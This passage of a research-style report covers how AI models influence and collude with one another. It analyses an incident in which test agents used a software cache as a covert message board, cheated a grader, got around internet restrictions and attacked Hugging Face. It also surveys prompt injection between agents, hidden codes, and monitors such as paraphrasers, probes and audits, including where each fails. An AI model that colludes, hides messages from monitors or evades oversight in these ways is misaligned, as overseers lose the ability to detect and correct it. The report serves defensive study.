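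A shared motive is the hardest explanation to rule out. Most of the agents were copies of one model, working on similar tasks and trying to fool the same grader, so they could reach the same idea separately, and some clearly did. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, and METR believes that two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. On 8 May, before any agent had left a note for another, an agent with an unsolvable task tried to get around its internet restrictions.

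A shared motive doesn't explain the timing, though. The 533 agents that METR tracked had all been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it within hours of one another, just after the news arrived. A wish to pass the test also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing, although several believed they had already lost it. Most plausibly, training and the test made the agents willing to cheat, while the messages largely determined which target they attacked and when.

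### Telling steering from cooperation

Agents that share a goal may follow a message because it contains useful information. A message steers an agent when it gets the agent to do something it would have declined to do given the same facts without the message. The transcripts aren't enough to fully distinguish these cases, because they record what each agent did after reading a message, not what it would have done otherwise. An agent's stated reasons are useful evidence, but they may leave out what actually influenced it.

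Investigators could better test whether the assignments steered the agents by replaying the agents' decisions. They would take a transcript up to the moment before an agent read an assignment, then continue it many times under each of three conditions: the agent reads the assignment, reads the same news about Hugging Face with no request attached, or reads neither. If the agent joined in 80 of 100 replays after the assignment, 75 after the news alone and 10 after neither, the news would have mattered much more than the request. If it joined in only 15 after the news alone, there would be a strong case that the request steered it.

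Such a test would work best on transcripts in which an agent had already objected, like the one that paused before the "GO" message. A replay could show whether the agent would have resumed anyway. METR could not run this test on the main participant, the internal model, because it had no access to the model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The test would be possible with Sol, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, and its results might not apply to the internal model.

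On the available evidence, most of the attack looks like voluntary cooperation among agents that were already trying to cheat. The recruiters' appeals and the six-minute deadline show signs of steering, but these are a few examples from an enormous record. The outcome was harmful either way. By sharing discoveries and dividing the work, the agents reached results that METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

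### A board that people could read

The board was a covert channel, since OpenAI never meant Artifactory to carry messages, but it wasn't steganography. The agents wrote mostly in abbreviated English, in capitals with underscores between words, and didn't try to give their messages an innocent second meaning. The abbreviations could be hard to follow without context, but anyone who opened the list of folders would have seen that agents were talking. The files were also mostly in standard formats, and METR decoded about three-quarters of those it identified.

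OpenAI staff saw some of this before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the earlier board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage in July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed within days.

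The new board ran for eleven days before an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate properly. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning.

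According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, the staff who received an alert let the test continue.

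### Suleyman's "Morse code"

In December 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described a less readable kind of signalling, telling Axios that AI systems had communicated in something like Morse code. According to IT之家's *微软苏莱曼：已发现多个AI“对暗号”案例* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he described several cases and said that some systems, when testers put pressure on them, left patterns in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, that another AI could interpret. PlayGround.ru's *Глава Microsoft AI заявил, что ИИ общались азбукой Морзе во время тестов*, a Russian report, repeats the comparison with Morse code.

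The two reports cover the same interview, so they count as one source. IT之家 names no laboratory, model or test, and gives no data. The Hugging Face incident supports Suleyman's broader point because it shows that agents can repurpose shared equipment to communicate. But those agents wrote words in Artifactory's cache, which stores downloaded software. Neither OpenAI's account nor METR's describes signals in a processor's cache.

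The claim is plausible, since security researchers have long known that programs sharing a processor can signal through its cache. If agents have done this, it would be much harder for a monitor to spot than the message board, because the signal would look like normal computer activity. But without records of the tests, outsiders can't check whether the second system decoded a message or whether the message changed what it did.

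## How being steered by a model compares with being jailbroken by a person

The agents on OpenAI's message board wrote openly to other agents that mostly shared their aim. The student models trained on number lists received no message, but in both cases one model's output changed what another did. The table compares all seven cases.

| Case | Who wrote the message | Hidden from a monitor? | Did the receiver cooperate? | Were shared weights or history necessary? | Did the effect outlast the conversation? | Harm observed |
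|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret code | A model, prompted by people or pushed by a reward | Yes | Yes | A shared code or key, except for messages in images | Not measured | Leak of inside information |
| Code learned through cooperation | A model | Yes | Yes | A history of shared rounds | Only while the receiver kept its records | Leak of a confidential finding |
| Training data | A model | Yes | No | Usually the same starting weights | Yes, in the weights | Harmful answers, cheating at chess |
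| Harmless-looking wording | People, using automated searches | The influence was hidden, the text was not | No | No, but related models responded more alike | Not shown | None |
| Planted instructions | People, and later a model trained to attack | From users, but not from a program reading the text | No, it mistook the text for an order | No | Yes, if the agent saved them | Harmful commands, in tests |
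| Persuasion | A model, in a search run by people | No | Yes, once persuaded | No | Yes, in the agent's files | Deleted files, in tests |
| Message board | Agents, without being told to | No | Mostly | Not shown, though most were copies of one model | Yes, later agents could read it | Attack on a real company |

When a person jailbreaks a chatbot, the text is usually readable, the model would have refused without it, and the effect ends with the conversation. None of the seven cases fits this description exactly. Planted instructions come closest, but they usually work because the model attributes them to the wrong source.

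Hidden messages and harmful actions mostly occur in different cases. The messages were in plain language when agents deleted files, ran harmful commands or attacked a company. The usual harm from hidden messages was that the sender leaked information. Subliminal learning is the main exception, because a hidden influence made previously well-behaved models misbehave, but it worked by retraining them.

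### The case for one problem

There is a simple argument that all this is jailbreaking under another name. A language model calculates the probability of a reply *y* from the text *x* in front of it:

*p*(*y* | *x*)

This formula has no term for who wrote the text, so a text that makes a harmful reply likely when a person types it makes that reply exactly as likely when another model writes it. A model that reliably refused harmful requests would therefore refuse them from anyone. Researchers have also found that reasoning models can write texts that jailbreak other models, with little human help.

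The author can still matter in two ways. The text may contain signs of who wrote it, such as a role label or an introduction, which changes *x*. The author also affects which texts get written, since a model may try wordings that would never occur to a person.

The argument also fits jailbreaks better than prompt injections. A request to install malicious software on a stranger's computer is wrong whoever makes it, but the one-dollar car sale would be fine if the dealer ordered it. A model is vulnerable to injections if it responds to the same words in the same way regardless of their source.

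Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects to sorting attacks by type because a shared weakness may need different remedies in different places. For example, a tiny disturbance in a model's numerical inputs and a poisoned document in an agent's memory both count as "adversarial inputs", but developers have to deal with the first in the model and the second in the software that manages memory. This is a good reason to keep the seven cases apart when choosing defences, but not to separate models from people, since either could have written the poisoned document.

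### What a model can do that a person can't

A cooperating receiver has no resistance to overcome, so coordinating with one is a different problem from jailbreaking. The blackjack player, for example, was already willing to collude. This difference comes from the receiver, whether the sender is a model or a person. A person who writes to a model with no safety training doesn't need a jailbreak either.

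Another objection is that similar models share expectations that people don't have. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had the beginnings of a code before they exchanged a message, and subliminal learning worked best between models with the same starting weights. A person can exploit such links too, but researchers needed thousands of trials to find stories that reversed a model's answers. Copies of a model may have some of these links without a search, so there is more reason to monitor two copies talking to each other than a stranger talking to either.

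Models can also adapt their messages at a scale that no person could match, so a refusal rate that is good enough against people may be useless against a model. Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success. A person who makes 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, while a model that makes 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%.

Training can also improve the attempts. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write prompt injections against GPT-4o, then tried its attacks on the more resistant GPT-5.4 without further training. The attacks succeeded in a third of 30 tests, whereas three standard attacks failed every time, even when injected in the same places. However, when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to choose the best place for an injection, it was not reliably better than a fixed ranking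 based on past results.

People built that attacker and set its goals, and they could have typed its texts themselves. Scale therefore makes the existing problem worse without creating a new kind of weakness. But it means developers can't judge a model's safety only by how it responds to people typing by hand.

### The same goal by three routes

The most important objection is that models may trust other agents more than they trust users or documents. If so, a model could comply with an agent's request after refusing the same request from a person.

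Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closest to testing this directly. They tried to get agents built on 18 models to install malicious software. The instruction came from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked teams of agents through a web page that presented the harmful step as a routine response to an error. One agent read the page and reported to the others. For comparison, the researchers also made the request openly as a user and tried standard injections in documents.

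Two other studies used different attacks for each route. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) targeted a system of six agents, and *AgentLeak* (2026) measured attempts to extract private data.

| Study | From a user | From a document or tool | Through another agent | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupinacci and colleagues | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% | Models that complied at least once |
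| Triedman and colleagues | 0–50% | 0–1% | 45–64% | Successful attempts, by type of team |
| *Beyond Single-Model Injection* | 19% | 43% | 31% | Successful attempts |
| *AgentLeak* | 79.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | Successful attempts |

Attacks through other agents were the most effective in most of these studies, but the differences are hard to interpret. In the study by Lupinacci and colleagues, all three attacks worked on 15 of the 18 models. The difference in success rates between the attacks came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which resisted the attack through a document, the attack by a user, or both, but obeyed another agent.

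The scoring also did not show how often each model complied. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each and counted a model as compromised if any attempt succeeded. A model that complied only 10% of the time would have had an 85% chance of being compromised at least once in 18 independent attempts. Comparing individual prompts is more informative. The most effective one compromised about 78% of the models when it came through a document and all of them when it came through another agent.

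Trust may not be the cause of this sizeable difference. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the other agent sent. The other agent also passed on just the command, without the urgent and manipulative wording that had surrounded it in the document, so the request may have looked less suspicious whoever it came from.

A follow-up test gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking network connections. The attacks from the user and the document still worked, but the attack from another agent failed because the receiving model took only the network address it needed and ignored the rest of the message. With a more flexible tool, the other agent's attack worked again. A model that simply trusted its peers more would have obeyed in both cases.

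Triedman and colleagues found the sharpest contrast in GPT-4o. It never carried out the malicious request when a user made it openly, but teams built on it did so in 58 to 90% of trials, depending on the type of team, when the request came through a web page. Because the web page disguised the request and the user did not, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the disguise.

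Passing messages between agents can weaken a refusal even when the messages aren't disguised. In one trial, an agent refused to write malicious code. A second agent then wrote some and warned against running it, but a third agent ran it.

Triedman and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a confused deputy, which David C applied to single models. An agent reads an outsider's text and reports it to the other agents, where it looks like a trusted agent's own finding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. On this account, the receiver obeys because it treats the request as already approved, which doesn't require any special liking for other AI systems.

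### Changing only the sender

Experiments that keep the instruction fixed are better evidence about trust. Guo and colleagues put the same instruction either at the end of a user's request or in a file that a coding agent would read. They used seven unsafe tasks, such as copying a protected system file, and counted attacks through files only when the agent had read the instruction. On average, GPT-5.4 carried out the task 76% of the time when the instruction was in the user's request, 26% when it was in the project's main documentation and 10% when it was in a data file.

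GPT-5.4 therefore gave users more authority than documents, as it should, but it also obeyed users on some tasks it might have questioned. Among other models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed instructions in files less than 3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 67% of coding tests. In *ASPI* (2026), attacks through the user's messages also often had success rates above 80%. Neither study tested the same request when it came from another agent.

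In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models respond to people and to AI agents, and found that the models refused agents more often. They took 696 requests, most of them for help in gaining power or taking it from someone, and rewrote each so that an AI agent was asking instead of a person, changing as little else as possible. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for the requests about power and rose by 43% for a control group of other requests that models tend to refuse. If a model refuses a person 20% of the time, doubling the odds means that it refuses an agent 33% of the time.

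Martorell and colleagues point out that this could encourage agents to pose as humans. The result may not hold for an agent carrying out tasks, because their models answered without tools and with reasoning turned off, and the requests about power didn't involve harmful or illegal methods.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) found the opposite for personal data in *The Interlocutor Effect*. They gave four older models private records and a policy on sharing them, then varied one sentence that said whether the recipient was a person or an automated agent. The models leaked data in 83.3% of replies to people and 94.8% of replies to agents. The difference almost disappeared when replies had to be in a structured data format.

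Another test with GPT-4o suggests that the technical setting explains much of this. The model leaked an average of 4.2 fields of data to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was not statistically significant. GPT-4o may have been less careful with the engineer and the agent because it seemed to be passing data through an approved process in both cases.

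Models can also favour whichever group they are told they belong to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open models answer questions after seeing seven others give the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 17.4% of the time when the others were labelled as AI assistants, 11.8% when they were labelled as people and 13.3% when they had no label. Arbitrary labels made a bigger difference. A model assigned to the "blue" group followed a blue majority 16.4% of the time and a green one only 4.2%. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects. The test concerned factual answers, and a model that adopts a wrong answer may still refuse a harmful request.

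The sender's apparent authority probably matters more than whether it is an AI. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents were more likely to answer an unsafe question when the agent asking had higher status. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports that a coordinating agent's trust in other agents depended partly on their displayed names. The coordinator acted on a risky answer 72% of the time on average, even when another agent contradicted that answer.

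Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, compared an example set by another agent with a claim of authority. Three recent models had to repair software, but could pass every test only by editing a protected file. When told that another agent had edited the file, they never did the same in 104 trials. When a forged message said that somebody in charge had approved the edit, they made it in three of 52 trials. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the other agent had set an example but hadn't asked for anything. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) also provides some contrary evidence, since the 16 models it tested acted on requests at similar rates whoever the message named as the sender.

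Agents can also resist direct pressure from a teammate. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a scripted teammate repeatedly pushed a model to take a dangerous shortcut. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted in at least 93% of tests, while the two weakest open models resisted in 56% and 59%. Even models that did well against one difficult teammate could fail in larger teams, where several agents applied pressure together.

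None of these studies kept a model's job and tools the same while sending it an identically worded harmful request from a user, a document and another agent. Without that test, the evidence supports only a limited version of the objection, which is that a request from an agent can succeed where a user's fails if the system gives agents authority or makes the request look routine. There is no good evidence that models generally prefer to obey other models, and *PowerBench* is evidence against it.

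### Why hiding and persuading pull apart

The plain-language attacks in these experiments worked without a secret code. Adding one would often have made them harder, because hiding a message makes it less persuasive.

Persuasion may require the sender to give reasons, answer objections or invent a convincing situation. With a hidden channel of one bit per sentence, the sender can tell a partner to start, but the channel carries too little information for persuasion.

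The receiver must also be able to find the message. If that takes a key, a code or a shared history, an unprepared receiver will see only the innocent text. The sender could openly explain how to decode the message, but a monitor could notice the explanation. If the receiver needs no preparation, an equally capable monitor reading the same text can usually find the message too. Secret codes therefore suit models that are already willing to cooperate, and attempts to persuade a model are usually readable.

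This conflict depends on the monitor seeing and understanding as much as the receiver does, which it may not. The white text in research papers, for instance, was hidden from human reviewers but not from their chatbots. A monitor that is a different model from the receiver may also miss patterns the receiver can read, as other models missed Gemini's. Researchers have shown that people can also exploit such differences by using steganography to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards.

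Having room for a longer hidden message doesn't remove the need for a prepared reader. Norelli and Bronstein's full-length hidden texts still required a key. Fable's pictures didn't require one, but any monitor that checked them could read them.

A few bits can still be dangerous if the receiver doesn't need persuading. In the security game, blocking a connection was already part of the receiver's job, so the message only had to indicate which one. A hidden signal could do similar damage if an agent is already allowed to make payments, delete files or approve requests and the harm depends on which ones it picks.

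Two of the cases avoid the conflict in another way, because the receiver doesn't have to decode a hidden message. Subliminal learning did this only through training. The reworded stories swayed models within a single prompt and contained no argument for a monitor to find. They come closest in these studies to hidden persuasion of an unprepared model, but researchers have shown the effect only on answers to questions, not on harmful actions the model would otherwise refuse.

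A sender could also win over another agent in plain language, agree on a code with it, and from then on send only short signals. Agents have persuaded one another openly, and willing pairs have coordinated in secret, but none of the seven cases shows an agent doing both. If one did, a monitor would have the best chance of catching it during the first conversation, when the sender still had to explain what it wanted.

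## Defences that inspect or rewrite the message

A monitor between two models can read each message and decide whether to let it through, or it can rewrite every message, suspicious or not, much as the wartime censor changed "dead" to "deceased". Rewriting can destroy a code that no reader would have noticed, but it leaves a plain instruction in place. Reading is more likely to catch the instruction but may miss the code.

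### How paraphrasing works

In the paraphrasing defence, a separate model rewords each message before delivery while keeping its meaning. A code that depends on the sender's exact words then fails, even if nobody knew it was there.

Cues that depend on wording should fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, twenty aligned cues raised a model's log-odds of answering "yes" from −2.94 to 3.06, a probability of about 95.5%. Suppose a paraphraser redraws ten of the cues at random, and a random cue is as likely to push towards "no" as towards "yes". The new cues cancel out on average, which leaves

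−2.94 + (10 × 0.3) = 0.06

or close to an even chance. Individual rewrites would vary. If each new cue adds or subtracts 0.3, about two-thirds of rewrites would leave the probability between 37% and 66%. A sender that expected this could use forty cues instead of twenty, if the message had room for them. Cues in the content would also survive, since a faithful rewrite of a list of animals names the same animals.

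### An early test

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much of a hidden message survives paraphrasing. A sender answered a question and hid a random string of bits in its answer. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, a decoder tried to recover the bits, and a judge compared the quality of the original and rewritten answers.

The researchers built the codes themselves, using programs that could call language models, because they wanted codes stronger than any that a model of the time was likely to invent. In most tests GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The paraphraser has to be unable to read the hidden message, because otherwise it might preserve it.

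Several codes hid multiple bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried fewer than two bits per answer, or about three bits per 1,000 characters. At that rate, choosing one of 1,024 prearranged plans would take about 3,300 characters, and spelling out "sell at noon" would take 32,000.

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of answers to general requests by 8%, but made little difference on maths problems. Some choices in a text are also hard for a paraphraser to change. It may not be able to replace an unusual example with an equally good one, or determine whether two steps in a computer program can be safely swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising senders for text that is hard to paraphrase.

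### What survives a rewrite

Later work showed that this result depends on where the code is hidden. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) had models hide bits in the kind of reasoning they used at each step of a solution instead of in their choice of words. A paraphraser that preserves the argument also preserves this pattern, as one would expect from Motwani and colleagues' theorem.

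Four open models used the code while solving maths and science problems, hiding an average of about four to six bits in each solution. After an ordinary paraphrase, the receiver recovered the entire message in 30% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of problem. A keyword-based code tested for comparison did worse every time, at 12% to 90%.

The high scores for keywords suggest that this paraphraser made fairly light changes. Each model also paraphrased its own work, whereas Roger and Greenblatt mostly used a weaker model. When Zhou and May used a different paraphraser for the maths problems, recovery rose by 29 percentage points for one sender and fell by 38 for another. A developer therefore can't assume a paraphraser that works on one model will work on another.

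Telling the paraphraser which kind of reasoning carried the code helped a lot. On the science problems, recovery fell from 89–99% to 20–41% across the three models tested. Those rates are still too high to be guesswork, and a real monitor would first have to work out what to remove. The researchers didn't test whether a monitor would detect the code, so detecting the channel may be easier than removing it.

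A fixed paraphraser also gives agents something to learn from, as the pairs that practised with one in the security-update game showed.

A faithful paraphrase preserves an open instruction, because the instruction does not rely on a code that rewording could break. For example, a planted instruction to send customer records to an outside address would still be in the paraphrased message. Rewriting may weaken an instruction by accident, as it did when OpenClaw agents passed on a worm in their own words, but a paraphraser that reliably removed instructions would also remove legitimate ones.

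The paraphraser is also a language model, so the message can contain instructions that might get it to copy a passage unchanged or add something. Lee and Tiwari's infectious text similarly got the model that rated memories to give it a 10. Roger and Greenblatt excluded such attacks because they assumed that a developer could train the paraphraser against a sender whose own training had finished. Developers don't have that advantage when the text is a web page or an email from a stranger, because the attacker can keep changing it.

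### Filters that read the text

A filter scores each message for signs of a planted instruction or harmful content and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Open injections contain text that a filter can detect, and most of the résumés flagged in the study of job applications did contain a hidden prompt. Messages between agents are harder to judge because they are full of legitimate instructions. An order to delete old files could be part of the job or an attack presented as tidying, and the filter may lack information about which files the user wants to keep.

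Filters do much worse when the harmful plan is not in the text. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of the discussions, some members had secret instructions to push through the worse option, and groups of two or more could plan in a private channel. Monitors read only the public discussion. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the discussions without a collusion attempt, then counted the attempts it caught before the vote.

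A classifier based on word counts caught 20% and a small language model trained for the task caught 18%. Two general-purpose models acting as judges caught 10% and 25%. Closer reading would not have helped much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. Even a program that knew every member's public position in every round caught only 5%.

A sender can mislead without writing anything false or harmful. For example, an agent trying to get a committee to choose an unsafe supplier could accurately praise the supplier's prices and delivery times and leave out its accident record. A filter could detect the omission only if it had information about the accidents and could identify them as relevant. The monitor in the security-update game had the same difficulty with accurate summaries whose wording revealed a secret.

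Filters can also miss an attack that starts outside the messages they inspect. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing abnormal to detect at either point.

### Statistical traces of a code

Steganalysis looks for statistical signs of a hidden message without decoding it. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a detector for agents that belong to different companies but meet in the same marketplace or review system. Nobody there can inspect all the models, so the detector uses only what is visible from outside.

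It combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's messages predict outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across repeated runs
- whether those patterns disappear when the agents' identities are shuffled
- how far the wording departs from normal messages in the same setting
- the timing of messages and actions
- the order and content of the agents' requests to tools

The threshold comes from runs without collusion. In the test, an opponent that knows how the detector works repeatedly changes its code to lower the detector's score, while still delivering a minimum amount of information. This is more realistic than testing against a fixed code, which a detector can learn. But the scores in the August 2026 manuscript are placeholders for experiments that Ghanem still has to run, so nobody knows how well the detector works.

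The paper does give a theoretical limit. If ε is Cachin's distance between normal and coded behaviour, measured with natural logarithms, and α is the false-alarm rate, then

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

The limit applies to any detector with the same view of the agents. If ε is 0.005, the square root in the formula is 0.05, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of cases. The sender who overused a rare wording in the earlier example gave away 0.53 bits per sentence, or 0.37 in the units used here, which raises the limit to 44% for a single sentence at the same false-alarm rate. Over 100 sentences, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits detection.

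A sender can spread a message over many sessions so that each one contains little evidence, but a monitor that links the sessions can add that evidence up. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, its margin above α is at most half of what the formula would otherwise allow.

### What activity inside the models reveals

A developer that runs the agents can inspect their internal activity, as Rose and colleagues did with the blackjack players. Their classifiers, called probes, score each agent separately, and the detector combines the scores, for example by taking the highest or by comparing the top two agents with the rest. Another version of the detector instead measures how similar the agents' internal activity is.

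One version caught every colluding pair in the blackjack games and raised no false alarms, but there were only 20 honest games, too few to show a false-alarm rate below 1%. On unfamiliar tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The detectors did worse still when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it. At least one agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and an agent's written explanation revealed this only twice. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best scored only 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding.

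Mohsin and Rahman suggest that this poor transfer arose from the original training data, in which every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision. To separate the two, they added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join.

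| What the probe learned to separate | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | Colluders from refusers | Same test, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders from honest agents, as in the original method | 6% | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Colluders from honest agents and refusers | 86% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Agents that chose to join from agents that chose not to | 45% | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The last two columns use the same scale as before. The second probe scores very well when the model's input includes the instruction and the private messages, but its score falls most of the way to chance when the researchers remove them. The unfamiliar input may explain some of the drop, but the third probe held up better under the same treatment, so the model's internal activity probably contains some information about the decision.

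Measuring detection after the vote inflated other results. A program that flagged any discussion with a vote for the worse option scored 0.99, because the researchers had defined successful collusion by those votes. A useful monitor has to raise the alarm while someone can still act on it, and this program detected nothing before the vote.

A probe that recognises an instruction could still be useful if the monitor can't read the agents' prompts. In another test, the researchers trained the goal into the colluders' weights, so no prompt mentioned it, and the probes identified these agents with a score of 0.995. That is encouraging, but fine-tuning may leave other traces that a goal acquired in ordinary use would not. Colluders can also adapt. Mohsin and Rahman cite a study in which warning them about a probe lowered the share it caught at a fixed threshold.

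### Judging messages by their effects

If the text and the models' activity give too little away, an auditor can look at what the agents do. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients, in which a program could score every possible outcome. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The researchers compared the average regret of suspected colluders with that of the other agents:

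coalition advantage = others' average regret − suspects' average regret

If the others could each have gained six points and the suspects only two, the advantage is four. A large advantage suggests that the suspects did well at the others' expense, even if their messages looked innocent.

The researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and repeated this with 19 models. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models, but the collusion score from a language model monitoring the messages rose by at least one point out of five in only two models. This is weak evidence that the monitor missed collusion, because any increase in advantage counted, and about half the models would have shown one by chance. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose in 15 models and the monitor's score rose clearly in 15, which is much stronger evidence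 of collusion.

Some agents also planned to collude but didn't, so neither messages nor actions are enough on their own. The audit's main limitation is that it requires knowing who the suspects are and what a good outcome would have been. An operator would rarely know either for open-ended work.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose comparing the receiver with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. They call this second model the sentinel. An auditor gives both the same task, with and without the message, and measures how much the message helps each of them. The difference is the steganographic gap:

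gap = receiver's improvement − sentinel's improvement

Suppose the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap between their gains is 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points, so three-quarters of the message's value to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel.

This approach needs no sample of normal text and can in principle detect even a perfectly secret code, because the code must eventually help the receiver do something. The security-update game came close to such a test, with a gap of roughly 70 points between a receiver with its history and one without it.

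In their own controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the monitor's ability. The auditor still has to choose a task for which the hidden information matters, because a test about travel plans will miss a message about passwords. A gap can also have an innocent cause, such as shorthand that two agents developed over months of work. If harmless-looking wording affects the receiver and the sentinel equally, there may be no gap.

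### When hidden messages are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents hold 100,000 conversations, 100 of which involve hidden collusion. The table applies three pairs of rates from the studies of internal activity to this example. The first pair is Rose and colleagues' result on unfamiliar tasks, and the other two come from Mohsin and Rahman's best probe at two thresholds.

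| Collusion caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1% | 38 | 999 | 96% |
| 86% | 1% | 86 | 999 | 92% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 59% |

More than doubling the detection rate barely changes the share of alarms that are false, because nearly all the conversations are honest and wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces many false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten reduces that share much more, even though the detector then misses more collusion. The share would also be much smaller for the same detectors if collusion were common. If one conversation in ten involved it, only 19% of the first detector's alarms would be false.

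These rates may be worse in real use. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set on familiar prompts no longer guaranteed the intended false-alarm rate when the prompts were worded differently. An operator would therefore do better to treat an alarm as a reason to check a conversation than as proof of collusion.

### Matching the defence to the message

None of these studies tested its defence on hidden cues like those in the reworded stories, so the entries in that column are inferences from how each defence works.

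| Defence | Hidden code | Hidden cue | Open injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Removes many codes in wording, but can leave codes in meaning | Should weaken cues in wording, but not in content | Leaves the instruction intact |
| Text filter | Usually misses it if the text looks normal | Misses it unless the text looks odd | Can catch it, unless it resembles routine work |
| Statistical detector | May catch it if it changes behaviour enough | May notice unusual wording | Not designed for this |
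| Activity-based detector | Caught it in blackjack, but collusion on unfamiliar tasks much less often | Unknown | May register an instruction to collude, even if the agent refuses |
| Audit of actions | Can catch the effects if the suspects and the goal are known | Can catch a measurable loss, but not its cause | Can catch a measurable loss, but not its cause |
| Comparison with a sentinel | Can catch it if the task depends on the hidden information | Misses it if both models are swayed equally | Misses it, since both models can read the instruction |

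## Defences that limit what a message can make a model do

Monitors and paraphrasers will sometimes let a bad message through, so developers also try to limit what such a message can make a model do. They can train the model to give outside text little authority, or surround the model with software that blocks certain actions even if the model attempts them.

### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's text has as much power as the owner's commands. Real operating systems avoid this by giving programs different levels of access. The paper proposes ranking instructions by source in a similar way, so that the model follows the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains such a ranking.

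Developers teach the ranking through examples of conflicting instructions. A system prompt might tell an assistant to keep emails private while one of the emails tells it to forward them all, and training rewards the model for obeying the system prompt. The 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 on a three-level ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily.

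Attackers can also exploit this training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model has learned to give more influence to text that software has put under a trusted label, which helps an attacker who can make a web page look like a user's message. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that text written in the style of a trusted message may gain this influence even under a less trusted label.

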